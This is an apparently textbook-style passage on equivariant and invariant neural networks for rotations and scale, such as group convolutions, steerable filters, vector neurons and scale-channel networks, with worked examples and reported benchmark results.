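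### One filter and its four turned copies

A small example is a 3 × 3 picture with the filter fixed at its centre, so that only the angle varies. The picture's rows are (5, 1, 0), (2, 0, 3) and (0, 0, 1). The filter has weight 1 along its top row and 0 elsewhere, so its response is the sum of the picture's top row, which is 6. An anticlockwise quarter turn moves the filter's weights to the left column, a second turn moves them to the bottom row, and a third to the right column. Rotating the picture a quarter turn anticlockwise changes its rows to (0, 3, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (5, 2, 0).

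| Copy of the filter | Response to the original picture | Response to the turned picture |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 6 | 4 |
| Left column | 7 | 6 |
| Bottom row | 1 | 7 |
| Right column | 4 | 1 |

The turned picture produces the same four responses, but each moves down one place and the last moves to the top. A larger picture would produce four feature maps, and each map would also make a quarter turn as it moved to the next place.

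A filter in the second layer has one weight for each angle. With weights (1, 1, 0, 0), it adds the top-row and left-column responses, so it detects a bright corner. Its turned copies have the same weights shifted by one, two and three places, giving (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1). The four responses are 13, 8, 5 and 10 for the original picture, and 10, 13, 8 and 5 for the turned one. Pooling, here taking the maximum over the four angles, gives 13 for both pictures, so the result is invariant. With a full-sized picture, pooling over angles leaves one ordinary feature map that still turns with the picture, so the network must also pool over positions to make the output invariant.

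Pooling over angles early can lose information. If the network took the maximum straight after the first layer, it would keep only the 7, and a picture with a bright top and bottom could give the same value as one with a bright top and left side. Cohen and Welling measured the effect on rotated digits. A network that pooled over angles after every layer had an error of 3.21%, and one that pooled only after the last convolution had 2.28%. The training set also contained rotated digits, so their result concerns data efficiency.

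### What more angles cost

Group convolution uses more memory than ordinary convolution because every filter produces four feature maps for quarter turns, and eight if the group also contains reflections. For quarter turns, Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters per layer to keep the number of weights about the same, which still left twice as many feature maps. Turning a small filter takes almost no computation, so the layer takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary one with the enlarged set of filters.

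*Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds rotation equivariance into networks that convert one kind of picture into another. In these networks, using t angles expands a feature map of n × n pixels to n × n × t values, and a p × p filter in the middle layers to p × p × t × t. With eight angles, a 5 × 5 filter has 1,600 values instead of 25, but the layer starts with only 200 of them and gets the rest by rotating those.

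The nonlinearity, however, needs no changes. Between convolutions, networks usually apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A quarter turn only moves the numbers in the feature maps to other places, so applying ReLU before or after the turn gives the same result. The layer can also add a learned constant, as long as it is the same for all four angles.

Quarter turns have the convenience that they carry pixels exactly onto pixels. A turn of 45 degrees leaves most weights of a filter between pixels. Tan and colleagues follow earlier work in writing the filter as a formula instead of a grid of numbers,

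φ(δ) = Σ_k v_k φ_k(δ),

where δ is a position, the φ_k are fixed smooth functions and training adjusts only the coefficients v_k. The network can evaluate the formula at turned positions for any angle. The resulting layer is exactly equivariant to its t angles on a continuous picture and approximately so on a pixel grid. Several designs differ mainly in their choice of fixed functions, such as Fourier series, partial derivatives or the bicubic curves common in image resizing. All of them still store one feature map per angle.

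### Filters that turn to any angle

Steerable filters remove the list of angles. The designer chooses the fixed functions so that turning any one of them gives a known mixture of the same functions. The simplest pair is

φ₁(x, y) = w(r) x and φ₂(x, y) = w(r) y,

where r is the distance from the centre and w fades to zero as r grows. The first responds to brightness that increases from left to right, the second to brightness that increases upwards. Turning φ₁ anticlockwise by an angle θ gives

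cos θ · φ₁ + sin θ · φ₂.

Convolution is linear, so the network needs to apply only the two original filters. If their responses at some pixel are 3 and 4, the response of φ₁ turned by 30 degrees is 0.87 × 3 + 0.5 × 4, about 4.6, and the largest response at any angle is 5, at 53 degrees. When the picture turns, the pair (3, 4) turns with it like an arrow, and its length stays 5.

The general definition is in Poulenard, Ovsjanikov and Guibas (2022), in *Equivalence Between SE(3) Equivariant Networks via Steerable Kernels and Group Convolution*. A set of filters κ, written as a list of functions, is steerable if κ(Rq) = D(R) κ(q) for every rotation R, where D(R) is a matrix that depends only on R. The responses inherit the property. If v(p) is the list of responses to the original picture, the responses to the turned one are

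∫ I(R⁻¹q) κ(q − p) dq = ∫ I(q) κ(R(q − R⁻¹p)) dq = D(R) v(R⁻¹p).

Filters with more angular detail come in pairs such as w(r) cos(mα) and w(r) sin(mα), where α is the direction from the centre and m is the number of times the pattern repeats around the circle. A turn by θ rotates the pair by mθ. A layer that uses every m up to a limit M stores 2M + 1 numbers per position and covers every angle, whereas group convolution stores one number for each angle on its list. But the layer's filters can't represent angular detail finer than M allows.

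ReLU no longer works on these numbers because it would make the layer non-equivariant. ReLU leaves the pair (3, 4) unchanged, and a half turn then gives (−3, −4). If the half turn comes first, ReLU maps (−3, −4) to (0, 0).

One substitute is a gate, which multiplies the whole pair by a number computed from lengths or other quantities that rotation doesn't change. Another converts the pair into responses at a list of sampled angles, applies ReLU to each and converts back, which is exact only at the sampled angles or in the limit of many samples. The networks for three-dimensional shapes below use a third, which relies on a learned direction.

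Poulenard and colleagues prove that steerable filters and group convolutions can compute the same functions for rotations and shifts in space, and they give an explicit formula for converting the weights of one into those of the other. They compare the relation to a Fourier transform, which describes the same signal by its frequencies instead of its values. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) explains a theorem by Kondor and Trivedi that a network is equivariant to a group if and only if its layers have the form of a group convolution. This rules out a third kind of equivariant linear layer, so the remaining design choices are how much memory to use, how to approximate a continuous group, and which nonlinearity to use.

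### Spheres

Panoramic photographs and weather maps cover a sphere, and flattening the sphere distorts it, so a rotation of the sphere doesn't correspond to a shift of the flat picture. The natural group is all rotations in space. Group convolution needs one extra step because the sphere is not a group. Two angles specify a point on the sphere, but a rotation in space takes three. The third angle is a spin about the axis through the point, which leaves the point in place, as Esteves shows with the north pole.

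*Spherical CNNs* handles this in the same way as the first layer above. It slides a filter over the sphere by every rotation R, with an integral in place of the sum:

[ψ ⋆ f](R) = ∫ ψ(R⁻¹x) f(x) dx,

where f is here the picture on the sphere and x a point on it. The output has a value for every rotation, and later layers convolve over the rotation group. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) sets out a second option, in which both input and output stay on the sphere. That saves memory, but *Spherical CNNs* objects that the conventional formula for it in effect averages the filter around its own axis, leaving a circular pattern that can't distinguish one orientation of an edge from another.

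Convolving over rotations with n steps per angle gives an output for n³ rotations, and in the later layers each one needs a sum over n³ values, so the work grows as n⁶. With 20 steps, one filter takes 64 million multiplications. *Spherical CNNs* reduces this with a generalised fast Fourier transform, which turns the sum into a product of matrices. Even so, its network for recognising three-dimensional shapes, with about 1.4 million weights, took 8 GB of memory for 16 shapes at a time and 50 hours to train. ReLU is exactly equivariant on a function defined for every rotation, but on a finite grid it creates detail too fine for the grid to hold, and the measured equivariance error was higher with ReLU than without it.

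### Points in space

Three-dimensional shapes are often represented as point clouds. Steerable networks for this data use spherical harmonics, which play the role that sines and cosines play in the plane. There are 2ℓ + 1 harmonics of degree ℓ, and a rotation turns each one into a combination of harmonics of the same degree. A degree-0 feature is a single number that rotation leaves unchanged, and a degree-1 feature rotates like a three-dimensional vector. A network that keeps one feature of each degree from 0 to 3 stores 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 numbers where an ordinary network stores one.

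Litany, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Neurons*, keep only the arrows, which makes the construction much simpler. Each neuron holds a vector with three coordinates, and C neurons form a matrix V with C rows. Rotating the object multiplies V by a rotation matrix R on the right. A linear layer multiplies V by a learned matrix W on the left, and the order of the two doesn't matter:

W(VR) = (WV)R.

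The layer can't add a learned constant vector, because that vector would not rotate with the object. Subtracting the centre of the point cloud beforehand removes the effect of shifts.

The nonlinearity computes two vectors from V with separate learned weights, a feature q and a direction k. If their inner product is not negative, q passes through unchanged. Otherwise the layer removes the component of q along k. For example, if q = (1, −2, 0) and k = (0, 1, 0), the output is (1, 0, 0). When the object turns, q and k turn with it and their inner product stays the same, so the output turns as well. Applying ReLU to each coordinate lacks this property because it removes negative parts along the same three axes however the object is turned.

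A classifier also needs an invariant output. In the network of Litany and colleagues, a layer computes three vectors T from V, then takes the inner products of the features with those vectors, V Tᵀ. Since (VR)(TR)ᵀ = V R Rᵀ Tᵀ = V Tᵀ, the rotation cancels. Batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages over many training examples, also needs adjusting. Averaging vectors from objects in different orientations is meaningless, so the layer averages only their lengths.

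The symmetry survives training because the matrix W contains no entry that could break it. Wang trained the same network of such layers with three standard optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights. The largest deviation from exact symmetry was about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is the rounding error of the arithmetic, compared with 0.665 for an ordinary network. In a small separate test, a layer that started out equivariant but had unrestricted weights drifted away from the symmetry under both optimisers he tried.

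### Tests on orientations absent from training

*Spherical CNNs* gives the simplest check, using digits placed on the northern hemisphere of a sphere and, in a second version of the dataset, rotated at random. It compared a planar CNN with about 68,000 weights to a spherical one with about 58,000. When both were trained and tested on unrotated digits, the planar network scored 98% and the spherical one 96%. On rotated test digits, the planar network was at chance after training on unrotated digits, as described earlier. Training on rotated digits raised it only to 23%, while the spherical network reached 95%. Part of the spherical network's advantage therefore came from handling the distortion caused by flattening the sphere, which is separate from the guarantee for unseen angles.

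Litany and colleagues ran a more realistic test on ModelNet40, training on 9,843 shapes and testing on the rest. They rebuilt two standard networks for point clouds, PointNet and DGCNN, with vector neurons (VN). In one setup, they turned the training shapes only about the vertical axis and the test shapes in every direction. The table gives the percentage of test shapes each network classified correctly.

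| Network | Vertical turns in training and test | Vertical turns in training, all rotations in test | All rotations in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 85.9 | 19.6 | 74.7 |
| VN-PointNet | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.2 |
| DGCNN | 90.3 | 33.8 | 88.6 |
| VN-DGCNN | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.2 |

Both VN networks scored the same on upright and tilted shapes, as the guarantee requires, but VN-PointNet was mediocre on both. It scored more than eight points below plain PointNet on upright shapes and beat it only when the test included tilted ones. The loss may come partly from ModelNet40's alignment, which an invariant network can't use, and partly from size, since the VN networks had at most about two ninths as many weights as their ordinary versions. VN-DGCNN scored less than one point below plain DGCNN on upright shapes. The ranking on upright shapes is a poor guide to the ranking on tilted ones.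 ShellNet, the most accurate network in the comparison on upright shapes, scored 93.1% on those and 19.9% on tilted ones.

Poulenard and colleagues used the same split to compare nonlinearities in steerable networks: ReLU at 60 sampled rotations, at 256 sampled rotations, and at 64 points on a sphere, which has one dimension fewer than the space of rotations. The three scored 88.2%, 88.4% and 89.3% when training included all rotations, but 67.2%, 81.1% and 88.2% when it included only turns about the vertical axis. The choice of nonlinearity therefore mattered much more when some test orientations were missing from training. *PDO-eS2CNNs* used the same 60 icosahedral rotations and had a similar loss at other angles.

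Every part of the network has to respect the symmetry, as another experiment by Litany and colleagues illustrates. The task was to reconstruct a complete surface from 300 noisy points, scored by the overlap between the reconstruction and the true shape, where 100 is perfect. An existing network trained on aligned shapes scored 71.4 on aligned test shapes and 30.9 on rotated ones. Replacing only its second half, the decoder, with an invariant version left the score on rotated shapes almost unchanged at 31.0. Replacing the first half as well raised it to 69.3.

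Wang's 2026 preprint tests the same question on networks that predict how a scene will change, using laptop-scale experiments. In the main design, the training data cover a limited range of orientations, such as turns between 0 and 90 degrees about one axis, and the test rotates held-out examples across the rest of the group. The ordinary comparison network had 4.5 to 7.4 times as many weights as the network with built-in symmetry in the main tests, but it was a weak baseline because its training included no rotated copies. When Wang trained it on rotated copies from the whole group, its error outside the original range was only 1.06 to 1.46 times its error inside, compared with the median factor of 17 in the three-dimensional experiment described earlier.

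The overall factor is less informative than the breakdown for a simulated task in which a pusher moves a block across a table. As before, an error of 1 is no better than predicting that nothing changes.

| Predicted quantity | Equivariant network, all orientations | Ordinary network, training orientations | Ordinary network, worst unseen orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the pusher | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.089 |
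| Position of the block | 0.563 | 0.72 | 1.21 |
| Direction of the block | 0.563 | 0.77 | 2.33 |

All three of the ordinary network's predictions got worse, but only those about the block became useless. The pusher's error grew about fiftyfold but was still small, while the error for the block's direction only tripled but ended far above 1. According to Wang, the pusher's error stayed small because its position follows its commands almost linearly, and a linear relation fitted on some orientations carries over to others. The ratio of error outside the training range to error inside it is therefore not enough to tell whether a network has failed.

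The same caution applies to Wang's test on 1,240 movements from 40 recorded episodes of real robot arms. The arm nearly always pointed downwards, so training lacked most other orientations. The equivariant network's error was 0.003 at every orientation. The ordinary network had 4.5 times as many weights and an error of 0.004, which grew by a factor of 11.4 under random rotations, to roughly 0.05, still far below 1. Wang also produced the unseen orientations by rotating the recorded data, not by recording the arm again. This is valid for the geometry of how a hand moves in response to a command, but it can't show the effects of forces such as gravity, which would differ for an arm that really pointed sideways.

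Wang then had a planner use the networks to choose the pusher's actions, and ran 48 tasks in their original orientation and again after rotation. When the planner had the same symmetry as the equivariant network, rotating the tasks did not change the final error in the block's angle with that network, but raised it by an average of 3.7 degrees with the ordinary one. Wang's original planner limited each action to a square range, which is symmetric only under quarter turns. With that planner, rotation changed the equivariant network's results on individual tasks by up to 34 degrees, although the average change was not distinguishable from zero. The square range made the system as a whole less equivariant, even though the network's predictions were as equivariant as before.

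## Building in changes of scale

A cup looks about half as large from twice as far away, but it is still a cup. Size therefore looks like a natural candidate for a built-in symmetry, since resizing any picture follows a known rule that multiplies all distances from the centre by the same factor. But Jansson and Lindeberg (2020), in *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales*, point out two difficulties that don't arise with rotations. There is no smallest or largest size, and resizing a digital image changes its resolution.

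### Why size is harder than position or angle

Four copies of a filter are enough for quarter turns, because a fifth turn repeats the first. Doublings in size never repeat, so the same approach would need infinitely many copies. Shifts don't repeat either, but a shifted object keeps all its pixels until it reaches the edge of the picture.

Resizing is also hard to undo. Halving the width and height of a 32 × 32 picture leaves 16 × 16 pixels, a quarter of the original number, and no rule can restore the lost detail. Doubling the width and height of a picture about its centre, in a frame of fixed size, pushes three quarters of its area out of view. Real images therefore have this symmetry only within limits. The object must be large enough for its details to survive and small enough to fit in the frame, and the designer must choose a range of sizes between those limits. Jansson and Lindeberg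 (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, note that sizes in natural images vary by factors of 100 or more. They doubt that one kind of processing can cover such a range, since a distant object a few pixels wide looks very different from the same object close up.

An ordinary CNN has no structure that relates one size to another. Its filters have a fixed width in pixels, often 3 or 5, and the number of layers determines how large a region each final response covers. Together these tune the network to a particular size.

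### One network applied to many resized copies

A scale-channel network classifies a picture in four steps:

1. Make copies of the picture, resized by a fixed list of factors such as ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4.
2. Apply the same network, with the same weights, to every copy. Each of these applications is a scale channel, and it gives one score per class.
3. For each class, take the maximum or the average of its scores over the channels.
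4. Choose the class with the highest result.

Write I for the picture, I_t for the picture enlarged by a factor t, and φ for the shared network. The channel with factor s computes φ(I_s). If the input is I_t instead, the same channel computes φ(I_st), which is what the channel with factor st computed for the original. Enlarging the picture therefore only moves the scores along the list of channels, which is a form of equivariance. If the list contains every possible factor, then st runs through the whole list as s does, and

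max_s φ(I_st) = max_s φ(I_s).

The result is invariant. The argument also works if the list contains all whole powers of one number, such as √2, and t is one of them. The step fails for a finite list, because some scores move off the end.

For example, suppose the shared network gives the class "seven" a score of 8 when the seven is 28 pixels tall, 2 when it is 56 pixels, 1 when it is 14 pixels and 0 at the other heights that occur. The five channels have the factors listed above.

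| Height of the seven in the input | Scores in the five channels | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 pixels | 0, 0, 1, 8, 2 | 8 | 2.2 |
| 28 pixels | 0, 1, 8, 2, 0 | 8 | 2.2 |
| 56 pixels | 1, 8, 2, 0, 0 | 8 | 2.2 |
| 112 pixels | 8, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 224 pixels | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.4 |

The maximum stays the same from 14 to 112 pixels and then falls sharply, because no channel shrinks the largest seven enough. The example also relies on the network giving low scores to digits of the wrong size. If it gave a badly enlarged seven a high score for the class "one", that score could enter the list as the picture changed size and alter the answer. Jansson and Lindeberg therefore recommend adding a few extra channels beyond each end of the intended range and training all channels together from scratch, so that the network can learn to suppress responses to digits far too large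 or too small. In their tests, channels with weights from earlier training generalised considerably worse.

### Two designs that lose the invariance

Some earlier networks used a fully connected layer instead of the maximum in step 3, with a separate weight for every score from every channel. When the seven in the example grows from 28 to 56 pixels, its score of 8 moves from the third channel to the second and is multiplied by a different weight. The layer would be invariant if the weights were equal in all channels, but nothing in training enforces that. If all training digits have the same size, the weights for distant channels hardly affect the training error and can take almost any value.

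Another design keeps the maximum but changes what each channel processes. Enlarged copies are bigger than the shared network's input window, so the network slides over each copy and keeps its highest score. OverFeat, an object detector, uses a similar arrangement. For the proof to work, the fourfold channel applied to a small digit must give the same result as the channel with factor 1 applied to that digit after a fourfold enlargement. But if the frame and the window are both 112 pixels wide, the fourfold channel slides over a copy 448 pixels wide, while the other channel receives only the middle 112 pixels. The results can differ because the extra positions can show only part of a digit, and a deep network may respond strongly to that part, for example because the upper loop of an 8 resembles a 0.

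Jansson and Lindeberg's own design gives every channel a single window of the same size at the centre of its copy. In the fourfold copy, that window covers the middle quarter of the picture's width in fine detail. In the copy at half size, it covers the whole picture and some padding in coarse detail. With these windows, the two channels in the last example receive the same 112 pixels, so the proof holds again. They call the design foveated, after the fovea, the central area of the retina where human vision is sharpest. The design assumes that the object is in the middle of the picture, and an off-centre object requires an additional search over positions.

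### Digits at sizes absent from training

To test these designs, Jansson and Lindeberg made MNIST Large Scale, in which digits appear in frames of 112 × 112 pixels at ½ to 8 times their original size. At size 4 the original 28-pixel image fills the frame, and above about size 5.7, parts of the digit are usually missing. They trained each network on 50,000 digits of a single size (1, 2 or 4) and averaged the results over three runs. The scale-channel networks had about 70,000 weights. The ordinary CNN had about 90,000 and twice as many convolutional layers, because a shallower one could not cover the largest digits.

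The table gives average accuracy (%) over three ranges of test sizes after training only on size 2, which is in the middle range.

| Network | Sizes ½ to 1 | Sizes 1 to 4 | Sizes 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 27.87 | 79.88 | 26.08 |
| Channels joined by a fully connected layer | 22.35 | 78.17 | 22.71 |
| Sliding window, maximum | 96.87 | 97.96 | 69.28 |
| Foveated, maximum | 99.15 | 99.31 | 92.72 |
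| Foveated, average | 99.14 | 99.36 | 96.55 |

The ordinary CNN's accuracy dropped sharply once the size differed from the training size by more than a factor of about 1.4. Joining the channels with a fully connected layer was no better, even though Jansson and Lindeberg picked the best of many versions. That version had only three channels, because adding more made it worse. When trained on size 4, this network scored 2.57% on sizes ½ to 1, well below the 10% that guessing would give. The sliding-window network did much better, but had trouble with digits larger than those in training, where partial views are most common.

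Over the eightfold range from ½ to 4, the two foveated networks had average accuracies between 99.11% and 99.27%, whichever size they were trained on. This is probably as close to the guarantee as a finite network can come. Accuracy was lower above size 4 because digits that no longer fit in the frame have lost information, so the drop doesn't contradict the symmetry argument. The channel that contributed most to each answer shifted in proportion to the size of the digit, which supports the proof's explanation.

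The range and spacing of the factors also matter. Foveated networks whose channels covered a narrower range of factors generalised over a correspondingly narrower range of sizes. Accuracy improved considerably when neighbouring factors differed by a ratio of √2 instead of 2, but closer spacing brought almost no further gain. Each extra channel means running the network once more, so √2 is a reasonable compromise.

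Training on more sizes did not help the ordinary CNN beyond those sizes. Trained on digits of sizes 1 to 4, it scored 99.09% inside that range but only 73.98% on sizes 4 to 8, where a CNN trained on size 4 alone scored 82.59%. On sizes ½ to 1, it scored 88.23%, almost the same as a CNN trained on size 1 alone. Training on varied sizes therefore taught the CNN to recognise digits at those sizes, but not how digits at different sizes are related. Inside the training range, all five networks scored between 98.82% and 99.40%, so testing there could not have shown which would work at other sizes.

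### Photographs with too few pixels

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Jansson and Lindeberg trained on the original photographs and tested on copies resized by factors from ½ to 2. The conditions for the guarantee don't hold here. The photographs have little detail to begin with, and they are cropped so tightly that enlarging them cuts off part of the object. When they shrank the photographs, Jansson and Lindeberg filled the rest of the frame with mirrored copies of the edges, which adds patterns that the originals lack.

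The foveated networks still outperformed an ordinary CNN. At half size, their accuracy was over 70%, compared with about 40% for the CNN. At double size, it was about 50%, compared with about 30%. A network that joined the channels with a fully connected layer also beat the ordinary CNN, which it had not done in the test with digits. Jansson and Lindeberg attribute this to the training photographs, which show objects at varying sizes and so provide some information for setting the weights between channels.

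### Resizing the filters instead of the picture

Applying one filter to many resized pictures is mathematically equivalent to applying many resized filters to one picture, apart from errors due to pixels. Gaussian derivative networks use the second option. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024), in *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, build each filter from a bell-shaped smoothing function whose width σ can take any value. The layer smooths its input and measures how the smoothed values L change from place to place. With L_x for the slope from left to right, L_xx for the rate at which that slope changes, and corresponding terms for the vertical direction y, the layer computes

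C₀ + σ(C_x L_x + C_y L_y) + ½σ²(C_xx L_xx + 2C_xy L_xy + C_yy L_yy).

Training adjusts only the six coefficients C. The powers of σ make responses at different sizes comparable. Suppose the smoothed brightness rises by 3 units per pixel at σ = 1. In a picture twice as large, the same rise takes twice as many pixels, so the slope at σ = 2 is 1.5. Multiplying each slope by σ gives 3 in both cases. The second derivatives shrink by a factor of four, and multiplying them by σ² compensates for that.

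A scale channel is a stack of such layers in which σ grows by a fixed ratio from layer to layer. All channels have the same coefficients, but each starts from a different σ, again spaced by factors of √2, and the network takes the maximum or average over channels as before. For a continuous picture and an unlimited number of channels, the output stays exactly the same when the picture is resized by a whole power of √2, and approximately the same for other factors. If the object isn't centred, the network can also take the maximum over positions. The formula has no term for brightness itself, so the first layer's output does not change if every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount.

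### Where accuracy falls off

Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained these networks on images of one size and tested them on images scaled by factors from ½ to 2. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and placed each picture in a larger black frame so that nothing was cut off when it was enlarged.

| Dataset | Accuracy at training size | At half size | At double size |
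|---|---|---|---|
| Resized Fashion-MNIST | about 93% | 4–7 points lower | almost the same |
| Resized CIFAR-10 | 85–86% | 8–10 points lower | 7–9 points lower |

A network with a single channel was equally accurate on Fashion-MNIST at the training size, but its accuracy fell rapidly at smaller and larger sizes. The loss at half size probably comes from missing detail. The loss at double size on CIFAR-10 needs another explanation, because this version of the test used 64 × 64 pixel frames, which held the whole doubled photograph. Perzanowski and Lindeberg suggest that mirrored borders or background textures may be responsible. Their results at half size are close to those of the foveated networks, but the results at double size are not comparable, because Jansson and Lindeberg kept the 32-pixel frame and cropped the enlarged photographs.

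Some design choices raise accuracy at one end of the size range and lower it at the other. Adding third derivatives to the layers raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the original size and above, but lowered it on smaller pictures, where a few pixels give a poor estimate of fine changes. Starting from a smaller σ had a similar effect. A designer therefore needs to know which end of the range matters more, as well as how wide the range is.

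Equivariance between channels was not enough for good accuracy. Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained a single channel, then changed its σ by hand to match the known size of the test pictures. The channel performed well, which confirms that the coefficients carry over between sizes. But when they copied those coefficients into several channels and took the maximum or average, the network generalised much worse than one whose channels had been trained together. They explain that a channel trained alone is never penalised for confident wrong answers about objects of the wrong size, and these answers do harm only when the network combines several channels.

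Joint training also allows scale-channel dropout, a regularisation method that randomly removes some channels' scores during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one size. On CIFAR-10 this improved accuracy on enlarged photographs.

### Traffic signs and aerial photographs

The STIR datasets contain objects 17 to 64 pixels across, placed at random in frames of 64 × 64 pixels. Perzanowski and Lindeberg used traffic signs in 16 classes and aerial photographs in 9, with only 25 training examples per class at each size. They trained networks on objects of 17–32, 33–48 or 49–64 pixels and tested them on all sizes. The Gaussian derivative network's accuracy was nearly constant across sizes for traffic signs but varied more for aerial photographs. Scale-channel dropout raised accuracy on both datasets and helped most with small objects.

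The comparison included SESN and DISCO, two networks that also have scale equivariance built in, and PixelPool, a network from the STIR paper. All three lost more accuracy at unseen sizes than the Gaussian derivative network, especially on small objects. Knowing that an architecture is described as scale-equivariant is therefore little help in predicting its accuracy at unseen sizes. The experiment doesn't isolate what caused the difference. The results for the other networks were taken from the STIR paper and averaged over 25 runs, while those for the Gaussian derivative network were averaged over five.

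### Deeper networks

The networks described so far are small by current standards, with at most about 430,000 weights in the Gaussian derivative experiments. Stacking more layers makes training difficult, because the signals that adjust the early layers become very weak. The usual remedy is a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. In *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026) prove that this preserves scale equivariance. In its simplest form the new layer computes

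ReLU(F + w ∗ F),

where F is the input, w is a filter built from Gaussian derivatives and ∗ stands for convolution. If the picture doubles in size and σ doubles with it, F and w ∗ F are both enlarged in the same way, and so is their sum. As in group convolution, ReLU doesn't disturb the match.

The deeper networks were significantly more accurate than the earlier ones and still generalised well to unseen sizes on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STIR. Perzanowski and Lindeberg also introduced a harder test based on STL-10, another set of photographs. They again trained at one size and tested over a fourfold range of sizes. Restoring the missing brightness term in the higher layers helped on this test.

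They also compared three ways of combining the channels and found that a smooth version of the maximum, log Σ exp(score), was the most reliable. For the scores 0, 1, 8, 2 and 0 in the earlier example, it gives 8.004. Unlike the maximum, it lets every channel contribute to training. In the earlier 2024 experiments, it gave the most even accuracy on Fashion-MNIST but did worse than both the maximum and the average on enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs.

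Starting with a single channel also made training more efficient and significantly improved accuracy on small objects, provided that training then continued with all channels together.

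## Augmentation, averaging and canonical poses compared with built-in layers

The layers in the last two sections need a new design for each group. Three other ways to obtain the symmetry work with any architecture: training on transformed copies of the data, averaging the network's outputs over the orbit of each input, and bringing every input to a canonical pose, one standard version of it, before the network processes it. These methods differ in whether the invariance is exact, which transformations it covers and how much computation it requires.

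### Training on transformed copies

With data augmentation, the training program picks a random transformation g each time an example (x, y) comes up, and trains the network on (gx, gy). For a classifier, gy is simply the old label. Over many passes through the data, training minimises the average loss over each orbit:

average over g of ℓ(f(gx), gy).

The resulting invariance is approximate. Training encourages the network to give the same answer for every version of a training example, but doesn't guarantee that it will do so for a new input. The invariance is also limited to the transformations sampled during training. For example, augmenting with quarter turns gives the network no training pictures rotated by 45 degrees.

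But if the program samples the whole group, no angle is held out of training. A new cup at 130 degrees is then an unfamiliar cup at a familiar angle, so the network needs only ordinary generalisation, not a special guarantee. This often works well. In Wang's 2026 experiments, described earlier, adding rotated copies from the whole group removed nearly all of the ordinary network's extra error at orientations outside the original range.

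Sparser augmentation leaves a larger gap. For their 2020 forecasts of a fluid heated from below, Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on a training set that was three times the original size and included transformed copies. The table gives its errors on transformed test data, in the paper's units. All the networks had similar errors on the original test set.

| Change to the test data | Ordinary network | Same network with augmentation | Equivariant network |
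|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity added to the flow | 2.94 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| All values multiplied by one number | 4.30 | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| Flow rescaled in space, time and speed | 1.96 | 1.01 | 0.85 |

Augmentation removed most of the damage, but not all. Tripling the training set samples a continuous group only sparsely, so more copies might have helped. Wang and colleagues also suspect that a network of fixed size may lack the capacity to learn both the symmetry and the behaviour of the fluid. On real ocean currents, their augmented networks predicted how energy is divided between large and small eddies less accurately than networks trained without augmentation.

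### Averaging over the orbit

For a finite group with |G| members, the averaged network is

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(gx).

This is exactly invariant for any f, because transforming the input only changes the order of the terms, as in group convolution. Suppose a network gives the class "seven" the scores 8, 1, 3 and 0 for the four quarter turns of a picture. The average is 3. If the picture arrives a quarter turn later, the scores come out as 1, 3, 0 and 8, and the average is still 3. For outputs that should turn with the input, the program undoes each turn before averaging:

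(1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹ f(gx).

Averaging needs one run of the network for every member of the group. An infinite group, such as all rotations, has to be sampled, so invariance is only approximate. If the sample is itself a group, such as the 36 turns by multiples of 10 degrees, invariance is exact for those turns but not guaranteed for angles between them.

Averaging can weaken a correct answer. In the example, the score of 8 for the upright seven is averaged with three scores for pictures unlike anything in training. Designers therefore usually combine averaging with augmentation, so that the network has learned something useful about every version that enters the average.

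### Bringing the input to a canonical pose

A canonical pose needs a rule c that finds, for each input, the transformation that leads from the standard version to the input. The program applies the inverse of c(x) to x and passes the result to the network. The rule has to follow the input, so that c(gx) = g c(x). Then

c(gx)⁻¹ gx = c(x)⁻¹ g⁻¹ gx = c(x)⁻¹ x.

The network therefore receives the same input for every version, so a single run gives an exactly invariant output. If the output should turn with the input, the program then applies c(x) to the output. The simplest example is moving a molecule's centre to the origin, which removes the effect of shifts. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, do this even for the network in their comparison that has no built-in rotation symmetry.

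Rotation is harder because the rule can be unstable. Suppose the rule turns a picture until its brightest quarter is at the top left. If the two brightest quarters have brightness 40.1 and 40.0, a little noise can reverse their order, and the network then receives the picture at a different angle. The output is still invariant to exact quarter turns, but small changes in the input can now change it a lot. If two quarters tie for brightest, the rule has no unique answer.

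Frame averaging handles ties by averaging over a few candidate poses. For a cloud of points in space, a program can align the directions of most, second most and least spread with three fixed axes. Each direction can point either way, which gives eight combinations, four of which are rotations. The program therefore averages over four runs, whereas full orbit averaging would need infinitely many. Clouds that spread almost equally in two directions remain a problem, because a small movement of one point can swap the axes.

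Some data have no obvious standard version. Wang and colleagues give the example of turbulent flow, where it isn't clear how to rotate different samples to a common orientation. They do standardize small patches to handle another symmetry, in which a constant velocity is added to the whole flow. Each layer subtracts a patch's mean, applies the filter and activation function, and adds the mean back, so a constant velocity added to the input is also added to the output.

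They needed this detour because a convolution and an activation function that are jointly equivariant to added constants can do almost nothing. Let λ be the sum of a filter's weights. Adding c to every pixel adds λc to the filter's response β, so an activation function σ has to satisfy

σ(β + λc) = σ(β) + c

for every β and c. It must then have the slope 1/λ everywhere, which makes it a straight line. A stack of such layers can compute only weighted sums plus a constant, which is no use for turbulence.

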